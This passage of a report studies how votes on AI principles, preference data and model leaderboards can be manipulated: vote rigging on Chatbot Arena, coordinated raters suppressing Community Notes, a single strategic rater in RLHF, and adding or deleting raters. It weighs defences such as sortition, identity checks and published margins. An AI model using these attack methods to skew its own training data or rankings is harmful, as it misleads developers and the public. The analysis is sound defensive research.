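The attacker needs far more prompts than votes because the site chooses the two models at random, and most prompts don't bring up the model the attacker is targeting. Random pairing is a fairly strong defence if the site also limits how many prompts one person can submit.

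That defence is weaker against the attack in Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. All the scores come from one fit, so a vote between two other models also slightly changes the target's position. Using about 1.7 million historical votes on 129 models, Min and colleagues found that hundreds of added votes could improve a model's rank if the attacker used every vote, including those between other models. In one demonstration, rigged votes raised a small model 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it one place.

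Both teams warned Chatbot Arena in 2024, and one worked with its developers on defences. The site already had bot protection, rate limits on voting and detection of malicious users, and it was adding logins and another bot test. Its developers said then that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. Model developers who hire raters through a vendor have more control over who takes part, so these vote counts probably understate the effort an outsider would need to attack their data.

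### Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, is closer to the 2024 constitution experiment in one respect, which is that it rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Users write notes on misleading posts and other users rate them. The algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n,

where μ is a general average, i_u is how generous the user is, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the user and the note on a line that mostly tracks political opinion. The remaining term, i_n, measures support that shared opinion can't explain. X publishes a note only if i_n is above about 0.40 and the note passes some further checks. Like the leaderboards, this system produces scores for single items, so the evidence doesn't transfer directly to committees of principles.

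*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites a finding from *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) that a coordinated 5 to 20 percent of raters can suppress helpful notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. They had generated the notes themselves, so they knew which were truly helpful. The bad raters gave low ratings to helpful notes from one side and rated everything else honestly. When the other raters were not polarised and rated notes from both sides equally often, about 20 percent bad raters suppressed every targeted note without affecting the rest. Under other assumptions about polarisation and which notes people choose to rate, 5 to 19 percent were enough to suppress 90 percent of the targets.

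This attack is manipulation rather than control, since the set of raters stays the same. Even without an attack, the simulated system failed to publish roughly 30 to 40 percent of helpful notes.

The simulations also tested a quality filter that removes raters whose ratings too rarely match the algorithm's own verdicts. It worked well against bad raters who acted independently until they made up about 12 percent of the total. Above that share, they shifted the verdicts so much that the filter no longer detected them. A developer who screens raters by how often they agree with the majority could run into the same problem.

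*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Stanford and X, studied added ratings using real data. Among notes with below-median scores and at least ten ratings, up to 10.7 percent could have crossed the publication threshold with fewer than ten coordinated ratings. Finding the exact minimum number of added ratings is a combinatorial problem, so the team added the rating that helped the note most at each step. The true minimum may be lower, but an attacker would have little need to find it.

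As a defence, X has since started recalculating each note's score using only the ratings it solicited from users, and it withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X solicited ratings from 1 percent of users, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts. X also looks for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes.

Protecting notes from suppression can make them easier to promote. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its support is at least as strong, on several measures, as the support for notes that X published earlier. In tests on past data, adding this rule to X's own reduced the share of targeted notes that one established account could suppress from 24.4 percent to 5.6 percent. But it raised the share of their targets that five accounts could promote from 4.0 percent to 17.7 percent.

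### One strategic rater in training

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study what happens when raters misreport their preferences to get a model they like better. In their formal setup, each of k raters labels n comparisons and values responses by a weighted sum of d known features. The developer wants the model with the highest average value across raters.

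Under one existing training method, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad, however many honest raters there are. In the proof, a rater who disagrees with everyone else exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody, including that rater, cares about. This is a worst case in a simplified model, so it doesn't show how much damage one rater could do to a real language model.

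Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one where no rater can gain by misreporting, achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average value. The proof builds on Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result, which leaves only dictatorships and two-outcome rules as strategyproof, and both can be terrible for most raters.

Their remedy is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's feature weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the model that does best under cautious assumptions about the remaining uncertainty. If five raters give a feature weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean and the median are both 3. If the last rater claims 100 instead, the mean rises to 22 but the median stays at 3.

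The guarantee requires that a model can adjust each feature independently of the others. It also needs a lot of data from each rater. Leaving out constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible responses, the bound on the loss in average value is

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

With 1,002 raters, the second term falls below 1 only when each rater has labelled more than about a million comparisons per feature. The method may perform much better than its bound guarantees, but the theory suits a small panel of experts better than a large public vote.

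A median also gives less protection against added raters than against exaggeration. If two fake raters join the original five and give weights of 100, the median moves from 3 to 4. If six join, it moves to 100. As with AV, an attacker who adds more fake raters than there are real ones can control the result.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also cite work on training methods that tolerate a certain fraction of corrupted comparisons, including ones whose labels an adversary has flipped. These methods don't address a developer who chooses whose honest answers to keep. For leaderboards, Huang, Shen and colleagues cite a case study in which replacing 10 percent of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. That is a small effect for so many votes, since deleting two well-chosen votes can change which model ranks first. Neither line of work establishes how far a reward model's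 scores would move, which also depends on how the network generalises to responses that nobody compared.

### From comparisons back to principles

Comparisons can also be turned into a written constitution, which brings the rater pool back to the choice of principles. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, do this in five steps:

1. A language model looks at individual comparisons and proposes principles that could explain the rater's choice.
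2. An algorithm groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons and records which response it favours, if the principle is relevant at all.
5. The algorithm ranks the principles by the number of choices they predict correctly minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top n.

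The last step is close to approval voting. Each comparison works like a ballot that adds a point to some principles, subtracts one from others and ignores the rest, and the n principles with the most points win. If every pattern of points can occur, choosing which comparisons to add or delete at this step should be NP-hard, as control is under approval voting. But an attacker can still use the same shortcuts, counting points and accepting a slightly larger attack than necessary.

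Introducing a new principle is harder because the algorithm, by default, discards any principle that is relevant to less than 10 percent of the comparisons. In a dataset of 648 comparisons, an attacker would have to add at least 72 more to keep a principle that is relevant to none of the original ones.

The clearest evidence that different raters produce different principles comes from an extreme case. Findeis and colleagues took comparisons on which four people had voted and reversed every majority choice, as if the whole pool had been replaced by its opposite. They extracted a constitution from 65 reversed comparisons and had a language model use it to judge new ones. The model agreed with the reversed choices 66 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for a judge without a constitution. With 324 comparisons, the figures were 61 and 34 percent. They also extracted constitutions for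 individual users and for demographic groups. A developer would want to know how few raters it takes to change one principle, but that can't be learned from reversing every choice.

The list can also change when the raters stay the same. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* reports that different ways of extracting principles can give constitutions that predict people's choices equally well but differ considerably in content. So a developer who finds a new principle on the list might not be able to tell whether an attacker put it there.

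A list of principles doesn't fully determine the decisions made with it, either. A language model that read the whole list agreed with a simple majority vote among the same principles only 73 percent of the time. When two different models applied the same principle and both found it relevant, they favoured the same response about 73 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for repeated runs of one model. A refined method called ICAI+, which drops weak candidate principles early and rewrites borderline ones, raised the agreement between the whole-list reading and the majority vote to 78 percent. Other follow-up work extracts principles with a different kind of neural network or through debates between simulated personas.

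### How much does one changed principle alter a model?

There is little direct evidence on this. The 2024 experiment changed too many principles at once to isolate the effect of any one. The work on extracting principles tests how well a judge predicts choices, but does not train a new model on each list. A direct test would train two models whose constitutions differ in a single principle.

A rough calculation suggests that replacing one principle has a small effect on average. If training draws one of 95 principles at random for each comparison, the replacement affects about 1 percent of comparisons. The old and new principles will often favour the same response, so even fewer choices change. If a judge instead weighs all 95 principles together, replacing one matters mainly when the others are almost evenly split.

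The reward model may not follow the principles faithfully anyway. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter that compares responses, and study reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Even if every principle favours response A over response B, a reward model that is linear in the features of a response can give B the higher score. They prove that this can still happen with more flexible models, such as polynomials of any fixed degree. The reward model can't fit every comparison, so training favours the kinds that are most common in the data or that involve the largest differences between responses. Whoever selects the comparisons therefore influences how much each principle counts, even if the list of principles stays the same.

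An effect that is small on average could still be large on one topic, such as the moon-landing question in the 2024 experiment. An attacker who cares about a single topic may need only one principle, and a developer who checks the model on broad benchmarks could easily miss the change.

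## What protects a vote on AI principles better than hardness?

Computational hardness makes an attack difficult to plan. Other defences increase the resources it needs or make it easier to notice, and which of them help depends on the adversary. For example, an identity check that stops fake raters won't stop an organiser from dropping real ones. Nobody appears to have tested any of these defences on a vote on AI principles, so much of the assessment below rests on this report's own worked examples.

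### Drawing the raters by lottery

In an open vote, an attacker can keep creating accounts until the target wins. An organiser can prevent this by drawing names at random from a list that existed before the vote, such as an electoral register, and counting only those people's ballots. This random selection is called sortition, and citizens' assemblies use it to form a group that resembles the population.

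When raters are drawn by lottery, the list they are drawn from protects the vote more than the random draw does. Under PAV and CC, slightly more than one fake rater for every k real ones is always enough to force a principle in, where k is the number of principles to be chosen, and a random draw leaves the ratio of fake to real raters roughly unchanged. Suppose 1,394 volunteers sign up to choose 95 principles. If all of them vote, 15 fake raters are enough. If the organiser instead draws a panel of 145 from the volunteers, two fake raters on the panel are enough, and an attacker with about 20 accounts among the volunteers can expect to get two drawn. If the panel is drawn from a register of a million people, the attacker needs about 14,000 fake entries to expect the same result.

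A closed sample also has drawbacks. Many people decline invitations, and those who accept may differ from those who don't. No register covers the users of a model available worldwide. The organiser could also repeat the draw until the panel looks favourable, unless the draw is public.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, the 2026 study that borrows the 2024 experiment's public constitution, tested sortition on training data from PRISM, in which 1,394 raters with recorded demographics compared model responses. An algorithm built a lottery over panels that matched US adults on seven attributes, including age, religion and education, to within 10 percent of each target. It chose the such lottery that gave the least likely rater the best possible chance of selection, then the next least likely, and so on. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 members.

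The team then fine-tuned Llama models of three sizes on different versions of the data:

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| Everyone, weighted by chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| US subset supplied with the dataset | 230 | 9,541 |
| One panel drawn by lottery | 145 | 5,737 |

GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of the constitution's 75 clauses and ranked the models' answers five times per question. The model trained on the panel came first at every size, followed by those trained on the US subset, the weighted data and the full data. At the largest size, 8 billion parameters, the panel version beat the full-data version in 61.8 percent of comparisons, although it had a tenth as many training examples. The weighted version beat the full-data version in only 52.0 percent.

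This is fair evidence that the choice of raters affects a model's behaviour, but the team drew only one panel and relied on an AI judge. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the US. The study measured how well the models reflected a public constitution, and had no attacker. Sortition from an open pool could even help an attacker, because raters from scarce groups are more likely to be selected and a fake rater could claim to belong to one. Under the weighted scheme, that claim would also give the fake rater's comparisons more weight. Both schemes do limit fake raters in one way, since submitting more comparisons doesn't give a rater more total weight.

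### Identity checks

An identity check ties each ballot to one real person, so an outsider can't submit hundreds of ballots. It works even against an AI agent that passes every behavioural test. It doesn't stop a campaign from mobilising its members or an attacker from paying real people to vote as instructed.

A check on raters can also drive away honest ones. If it removed 64 percent of 1,002 raters, as voter-database matching did in Mercer's survey, about 361 would remain. Four people who approve only the same principle could then force it into a list of 95 under PAV, whereas it would take 11 without the check, so vote buying would become cheaper. The check would therefore have to keep out most of the fake raters to be worthwhile.

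Identity checks also create a record that links people's names to their opinions on sensitive subjects. If the developer holds that record, it has more information when deciding which raters to drop. An outside body could verify identities and pass on only anonymous ballots, but raters would then have to trust another organisation.

### Favouring the status quo

Some voting rules limit the damage from fake voters even when nobody can tell which voters are fake. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2018), in *Reality-aware Sybil-Resilient Voting*, study electorates that contain sybils, the usual name in computer science for fake identities. Their approach gives the existing state of affairs an advantage over any proposed change. *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, a later version of the work, defines two conditions:

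- **Safety:** sybils can't change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters.
- **Liveness:** the genuine voters can change the status quo against the will of the sybils.

Shahaf and colleagues find that a rule can be safe with any share of sybils, but it keeps liveness only if sybils make up less than one third of the electorate.

A simple supermajority rule shows where the one third comes from. Let σ be the share of fake raters among everyone who votes, and adopt a change only if more than (1 + σ)/2 of all votes support it. If every fake rater votes for the change, the real raters must still supply more than (1 + σ)/2 − σ = (1 − σ)/2 of the votes, which is a majority of their own number. The rule is therefore safe. If every fake rater votes against, the real raters can win only if their whole share is large enough:

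1 − σ > (1 + σ)/2, which means σ < 1/3.

With 1,002 real raters and 100 fake ones, a change needs 602 votes. If the fake raters all support it, at least 502 real raters must also support it, and if the fake raters all oppose it, at least 602 real raters must support it. With 501 fake raters, exactly one third of the total, a change would need 1,003 votes, so the real raters couldn't pass it on their own even if they were unanimous.

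The organiser has to estimate σ, or at least an upper limit for it. In the platform tests by Zhang and colleagues, 6 percent of respondents on Prolific and 41 percent of a Mechanical Turk sample failed at least one check. If everyone who failed was fake, a safe rule on Mechanical Turk would make change impossible. The fake share can also be much higher for a single principle than for the whole vote. If only a seventh of 1,002 real raters vote on a principle and all 100 fake raters do, it is 41 percent instead of 9. A platform can reduce this problem by deciding which principles each account sees.

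For AI principles, the status quo would normally be the constitution already in use. Raters would vote on whether to replace one of its principles with a new one, and the new one would need a lead larger than the assumed number of fake raters. The status quo is less obvious when there is no constitution yet. Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, use the example of a country writing its first constitution after a dictatorship, and argue that voters must be able to choose "no constitution" so that the drafters can try again. They object that leaving the status quo off the ballot lets whoever organises a vote veto it. For a developer, choosing "no constitution" would mean training its models as before.

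Favouring the status quo also gives some protection against deletion. If a change needs a lead of more than 100 votes, an organiser who wants to pass it against a majority has to delete more than 100 opponents. But an organiser who likes the current constitution needs fewer deletions to block a change, and a developer usually wrote that constitution. The rule also disadvantages real minorities, because if 100 fake raters can't overcome a lead, neither can 100 real people with a shared concern.

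### Fixing and publishing the exclusions

A developer who drops raters after seeing their ballots can usually choose among several filters. Ten optional quality checks give 1,024 ways to clean the same data, and under approval voting a computer can try them all in seconds. Publishing the exact criteria before the first ballot arrives leaves only one. The criteria need to be specific, such as excluding anyone who fails two of three attention checks, because a phrase like "low-quality responses" still lets the developer decide whom to drop.

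Fixed criteria can't deal with a kind of fraud that nobody expected. Outside reviewers could handle such cases, provided they see only timing and account data, not what each rater approved. Fixed criteria can also be biased from the start if the developer knows from earlier surveys which opinions are common among people who fail a particular check.

The developer can also publish the result with and without the excluded raters. In the earlier PAV example with groups of 1,000 and 200 raters, dropping 101 raters gave the smaller group a second seat. Publishing both results would show that this seat depended on the exclusions, and outsiders could then examine the criterion used to exclude those raters. A difference between the results isn't evidence of wrongdoing in itself, because removing 101 fake accounts would produce the same difference.

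Outsiders can recompute the result if the developer publishes anonymised ballots and the tie-breaking order. This is easy under AV and the sequential rules, but under PAV and CC they have to solve a hard problem again. But a correct recount doesn't prove that the ballots are complete. The developer could make missing ballots noticeable by giving each rater a receipt code and publishing the full list of codes before applying any filter.

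Publishing ballots reduces raters' privacy. Few raters give identical answers on dozens of principles, so someone who knows a rater's views on some of them may recognise the ballot and learn the rest. A rater who can point to their own ballot can also prove to a vote buyer that they voted as instructed. Receipt codes should therefore confirm that a ballot arrived without revealing which one it is.

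### Stating a margin of safety

A published margin of safety would give the number of raters someone would have to add or delete to change the result. Under AV, it can be found by subtracting approval counts. If the last principle to get in has 610 approvals and the next has 598, even a tie would take at least 12 additions or deletions, because each rater changes the gap between two principles by at most one. Adding 13 raters who approve only the losing principle would change the list.

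The exact margin under PAV may be too hard to compute, but a developer can still publish a range. Optimisation programs that run out of time typically return the best solution found and an upper bound on the score of any solution. Suppose 1,000 raters fill ten seats and the winning committee scores 2,000 points. For an excluded principle c, the best committee found that contains c scores 1,934, and the upper bound for all such committees is 1,940. The winner's lead over the best committee with c is therefore between 60 and 66 points.

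One added rater can close the gap by at most 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/10 points, or about 2.93, so 20 raters can't close a gap of 60. A rater who approves only c closes it by exactly one point, so 67 such raters are always enough. The developer could publish that getting c in would take between 21 and 67 added raters. The lower limit applies to deletions too, since removing a rater also changes the gap by at most 2.93 points. For an upper limit on deletions, the developer can use the smallest successful attack that a greedy method finds.

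A margin is most useful alongside an estimate of how many raters were fake. If the developer suspects that ten accounts were fake, a lower limit of 21 on the margin means that those accounts can't have kept c out. If it suspects 60, they might have. The last few places on a long list will often have margins close to zero, and a developer could leave those places empty until it has collected more ballots. But a future attacker could use published margins to estimate how many raters to bring.

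### Can a rule be proportional and strategyproof?

A developer might hope to find a rule that represents minorities and also gives raters no reason to misreport. Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, proves that this is impossible even with weak versions of both properties. The theorem concerns rules that always return a single committee, and it uses three conditions:

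- **Proportionality:** suppose any two ballots are either identical or have no principle in common. If at least n/k of the n raters approve only c, then c is on the committee.
- **Strategyproofness:** a rater can't gain by leaving approved principles off their ballot. A gain means that the committee keeps every principle the rater approves that would have won anyway and adds at least one more.
- **Weak efficiency:** a principle that nobody approves doesn't win if the raters approve at least k others between them.

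No rule meets all three when k is at least 3, there are more principles than seats, and n is a multiple of k.

Peters found the core of the proof with a program that tests logical formulas, then simplified it until people could check it by hand. The proof starts with three seats and three raters, who approve {a, b}, {c} and {d}. Proportionality gives seats to c and d, and the third seat goes to a or b, say a. The second rater then switches to approving {a, c}. The committee must stay {a, c, d}, or the second rater could get that committee by dropping a. Next, the first rater switches to approving only b. Proportionality now gives seats to b and d, and the third seat must go to c, because if it went to a, the first rater would have gained by dropping a.

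Repeating moves of this kind leads to the ballots {a, b}, {c} and {a, d}, for which the committee must be {a, b, c}. But the third rater can drop a, which restores the original ballots and the committee {a, c, d}. That rater now gets both a and d, so the rule isn't strategyproof.

The condition that n is a multiple of k matters, because the program found rules with all the properties for some small elections that don't meet it. Peters also proves a version for any n of at least k², using a slightly stronger form of proportionality. Neither version covers a vote with 1,002 raters and 95 places, since 1,002 isn't a multiple of 95 and is less than 95², which is 9,025. It would be surprising if such a rule existed for 1,002 raters but not for 1,045, which is a multiple of 95, but the theorem doesn't exclude it.

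A strategyproof rule can still be open to control. AV is strategyproof in Peters's sense, but an attacker with enough fake raters can choose every principle on the list.

### Trading proportionality for resistance

The rules between PAV and AV offer a compromise. Sinay and Gonen (2026), in *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, study a family of Thiele rules in which a rater's j-th approved principle adds

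d/(j + d − 1)

points. With d = 1 this is PAV, and as d grows the rule approaches AV.

Sinay and Gonen ask how many other ballots a rater must know before it is safe to free-ride, which means leaving a popular principle off the ballot to give more weight to another. Suppose a rater approves a and c and knows that n/k others approve only a. Under PAV, a is then certain to win. The rater can drop it without risk, and their ballot counts fully for c instead of half. Sinay and Gonen prove that dropping a principle is never safe for a rater who knows at most

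⌊dn/(k + 2d − 1)⌋ − 1

other ballots. In return, larger values of d weaken the guarantee for minorities. A group that approves a common principle is sure of some representation only if it has at least dn/k members, or d times as many as under PAV.

The choice of rule also changes what fake raters can achieve. The table below applies these rules to the earlier example of ten seats and 1,000 like-minded real raters. The last column gives the result of Sinay and Gonen's formula for 1,000 raters.

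| Rule | Fake raters for one seat | For six seats | For all ten | Known ballots with which free-riding is still unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAV (d = 1) | 101 | 1,201 | 10,001 | Up to 89 |
| d = 2 | 182 | 1,167 | 5,501 | Up to 152 |
| d = 5 | 358 | 1,112 | 2,801 | Up to 262 |
| AV | 1,001 | 1,001 | 1,001 | Any number |

Under AV, a small group of fake raters wins no seats and a large one wins them all, while under PAV the group gains seats one at a time as it grows. Moving from PAV towards AV raises the number of fake raters needed to win the first seat and lowers the number needed to win the last, but has little effect on the number needed to win a majority.

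The better choice depends on the other defences. If identity checks can limit fake raters to a few hundred, AV or a high d can keep their principles off the list, as long as the real raters' support isn't too scattered. If a developer can't rule out a thousand fake raters, PAV at least preserves part of the constitution. A developer who worries about one harmful principle on one topic should care most about how hard it is for fake raters to win their first seat. But AV would also shut out 400 real people who disagree with the other 600, which may be worse than the attack it prevents.

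### The Polkadot elections

Polkadot, a working blockchain, uses a committee rule chosen to limit how many seats an adversary can win. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain without a central authority. Every day, holders of Polkadot's digital token elect 297 validators, the operators who add new entries to the record. The network is secure as long as fewer than a third of the validators misbehave. Each holder can approve up to 16 candidates, and votes count in proportion to stake, the number of tokens a voter holds. *Overview of Polkadot and its Design Considerations* (2020) gives decentralisation and security as the goals of the election, and equates decentralisation with proportional representation.

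Cevallos and Stewart (2020), in *A verifiably secure and proportional committee election rule*, assume an adversary who can create any number of voters and candidates but has limited stake. They want every group of seats to have as much stake behind it as possible. To measure this, they divide each voter's stake among the winners that voter approves, choosing the division that makes the least-supported winner's total as large as possible. That total is the committee's maximin support. They prove that it equals the lowest stake per seat behind any group of winners, so a high value means that winning any group of seats takes a lot of stake.

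Finding the committee with the highest maximin support is NP-hard. Cevallos and Stewart therefore designed Phragmms, a fast rule based on Phragmén's, with two guarantees:

- The committee's maximin support is at least 1/3.15 of the highest possible value.
- If voters with at least r/k of the total stake all approve the same r candidates, at least r winners each have the approval of someone in that group.

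The first guarantee limits how many seats an adversary can win. If some committee could give each of its members a support of t, an adversary whose candidates nobody else approves needs a stake of at least rt/3.15 to win r seats. The second guarantee protects honest minorities.

PAV has no comparable limit. In an example from Cevallos and Stewart, k honest voters have equal stakes, and voter i approves the first i of k honest candidates. One adversary with the same stake approves k candidates of their own. With 95 seats, the adversary's fair share is about one, but PAV gives them nine, because few honest voters approve the later candidates on the list. Phragmms gives them at most three. An adversary can therefore gain seats under PAV faster than in the example with 1,000 like-minded raters.

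Boehmer, Brill and colleagues (2023), in *Approval-Based Committee Voting in Practice*, tested several rules on 496 real Polkadot elections from 2021 to 2023. Each had between 18,202 and 48,025 voters and about a thousand candidates, and the researchers set the committee size at 300. They calculated how much stake an attacker would have to add to replace some of the winners with new candidates, as a share of the stake already voting:

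| Rule | One seat | A third of the seats | Half of the seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV | 1.1% | 14% | 27% |
| Satisfaction approval voting | 0.15% | 24% | 40% |
| Sequential Phragmén and Phragmms | 0.27% | 40% | 79% |

AV is the most expensive rule to attack for one seat, but the two Phragmén rules are already more expensive to attack for four. Without the limit of 16 approvals per ballot, a large attack on AV would be cheaper still. AV's figures are far below those in the example with 1,000 raters because Polkadot's voters don't agree on one list.

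These percentages are the closest published equivalent to a margin of safety for a committee vote, and for four of the rules they take almost no extra computation once the rule has run. Under AV, if ballots have no length limit, the number of added raters needed to replace 100 winners is the approval total of the winner ranked 100th from the bottom. Boehmer and colleagues found no such shortcut for sequential PAV, where coordinated ballots can reduce the number needed. Their attacker introduces new candidates with no existing support, so someone promoting a principle that real raters already like would need fewer added raters.

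At the time of the study, Polkadot used Phragmén's sequential rule. Cevallos and Stewart prove that this rule cannot have a guarantee with a constant like 3.15. The difference hardly mattered in practice, since the maximin support of the two rules' committees never differed by more than 0.0002 of the total stake.

Polkadot avoids the problem of fake voters by counting tokens instead of people, so splitting one holding among many accounts adds no stake. A public vote on AI principles could hardly do the same, because counting tokens can give a few voters most of the power. In the Polkadot elections, the 31 largest voters had, on average, more weight than all the others combined. Polkadot can also confiscate stake from voters whose chosen validator breaks the rules, but there is no obvious equivalent penalty for people who approve a bad principle.

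Its method of checking results would be easier to borrow. Cevallos and Stewart give a test that confirms both Phragmms guarantees in time proportional to the size of the ballots, even if an untrusted party computed the committee. Every committee that Phragmms produces passes. A developer could publish the ballots, the committee and the division of support, and outsiders could check the guarantees without rerunning the election. They would still need something like the receipt codes to detect missing ballots.
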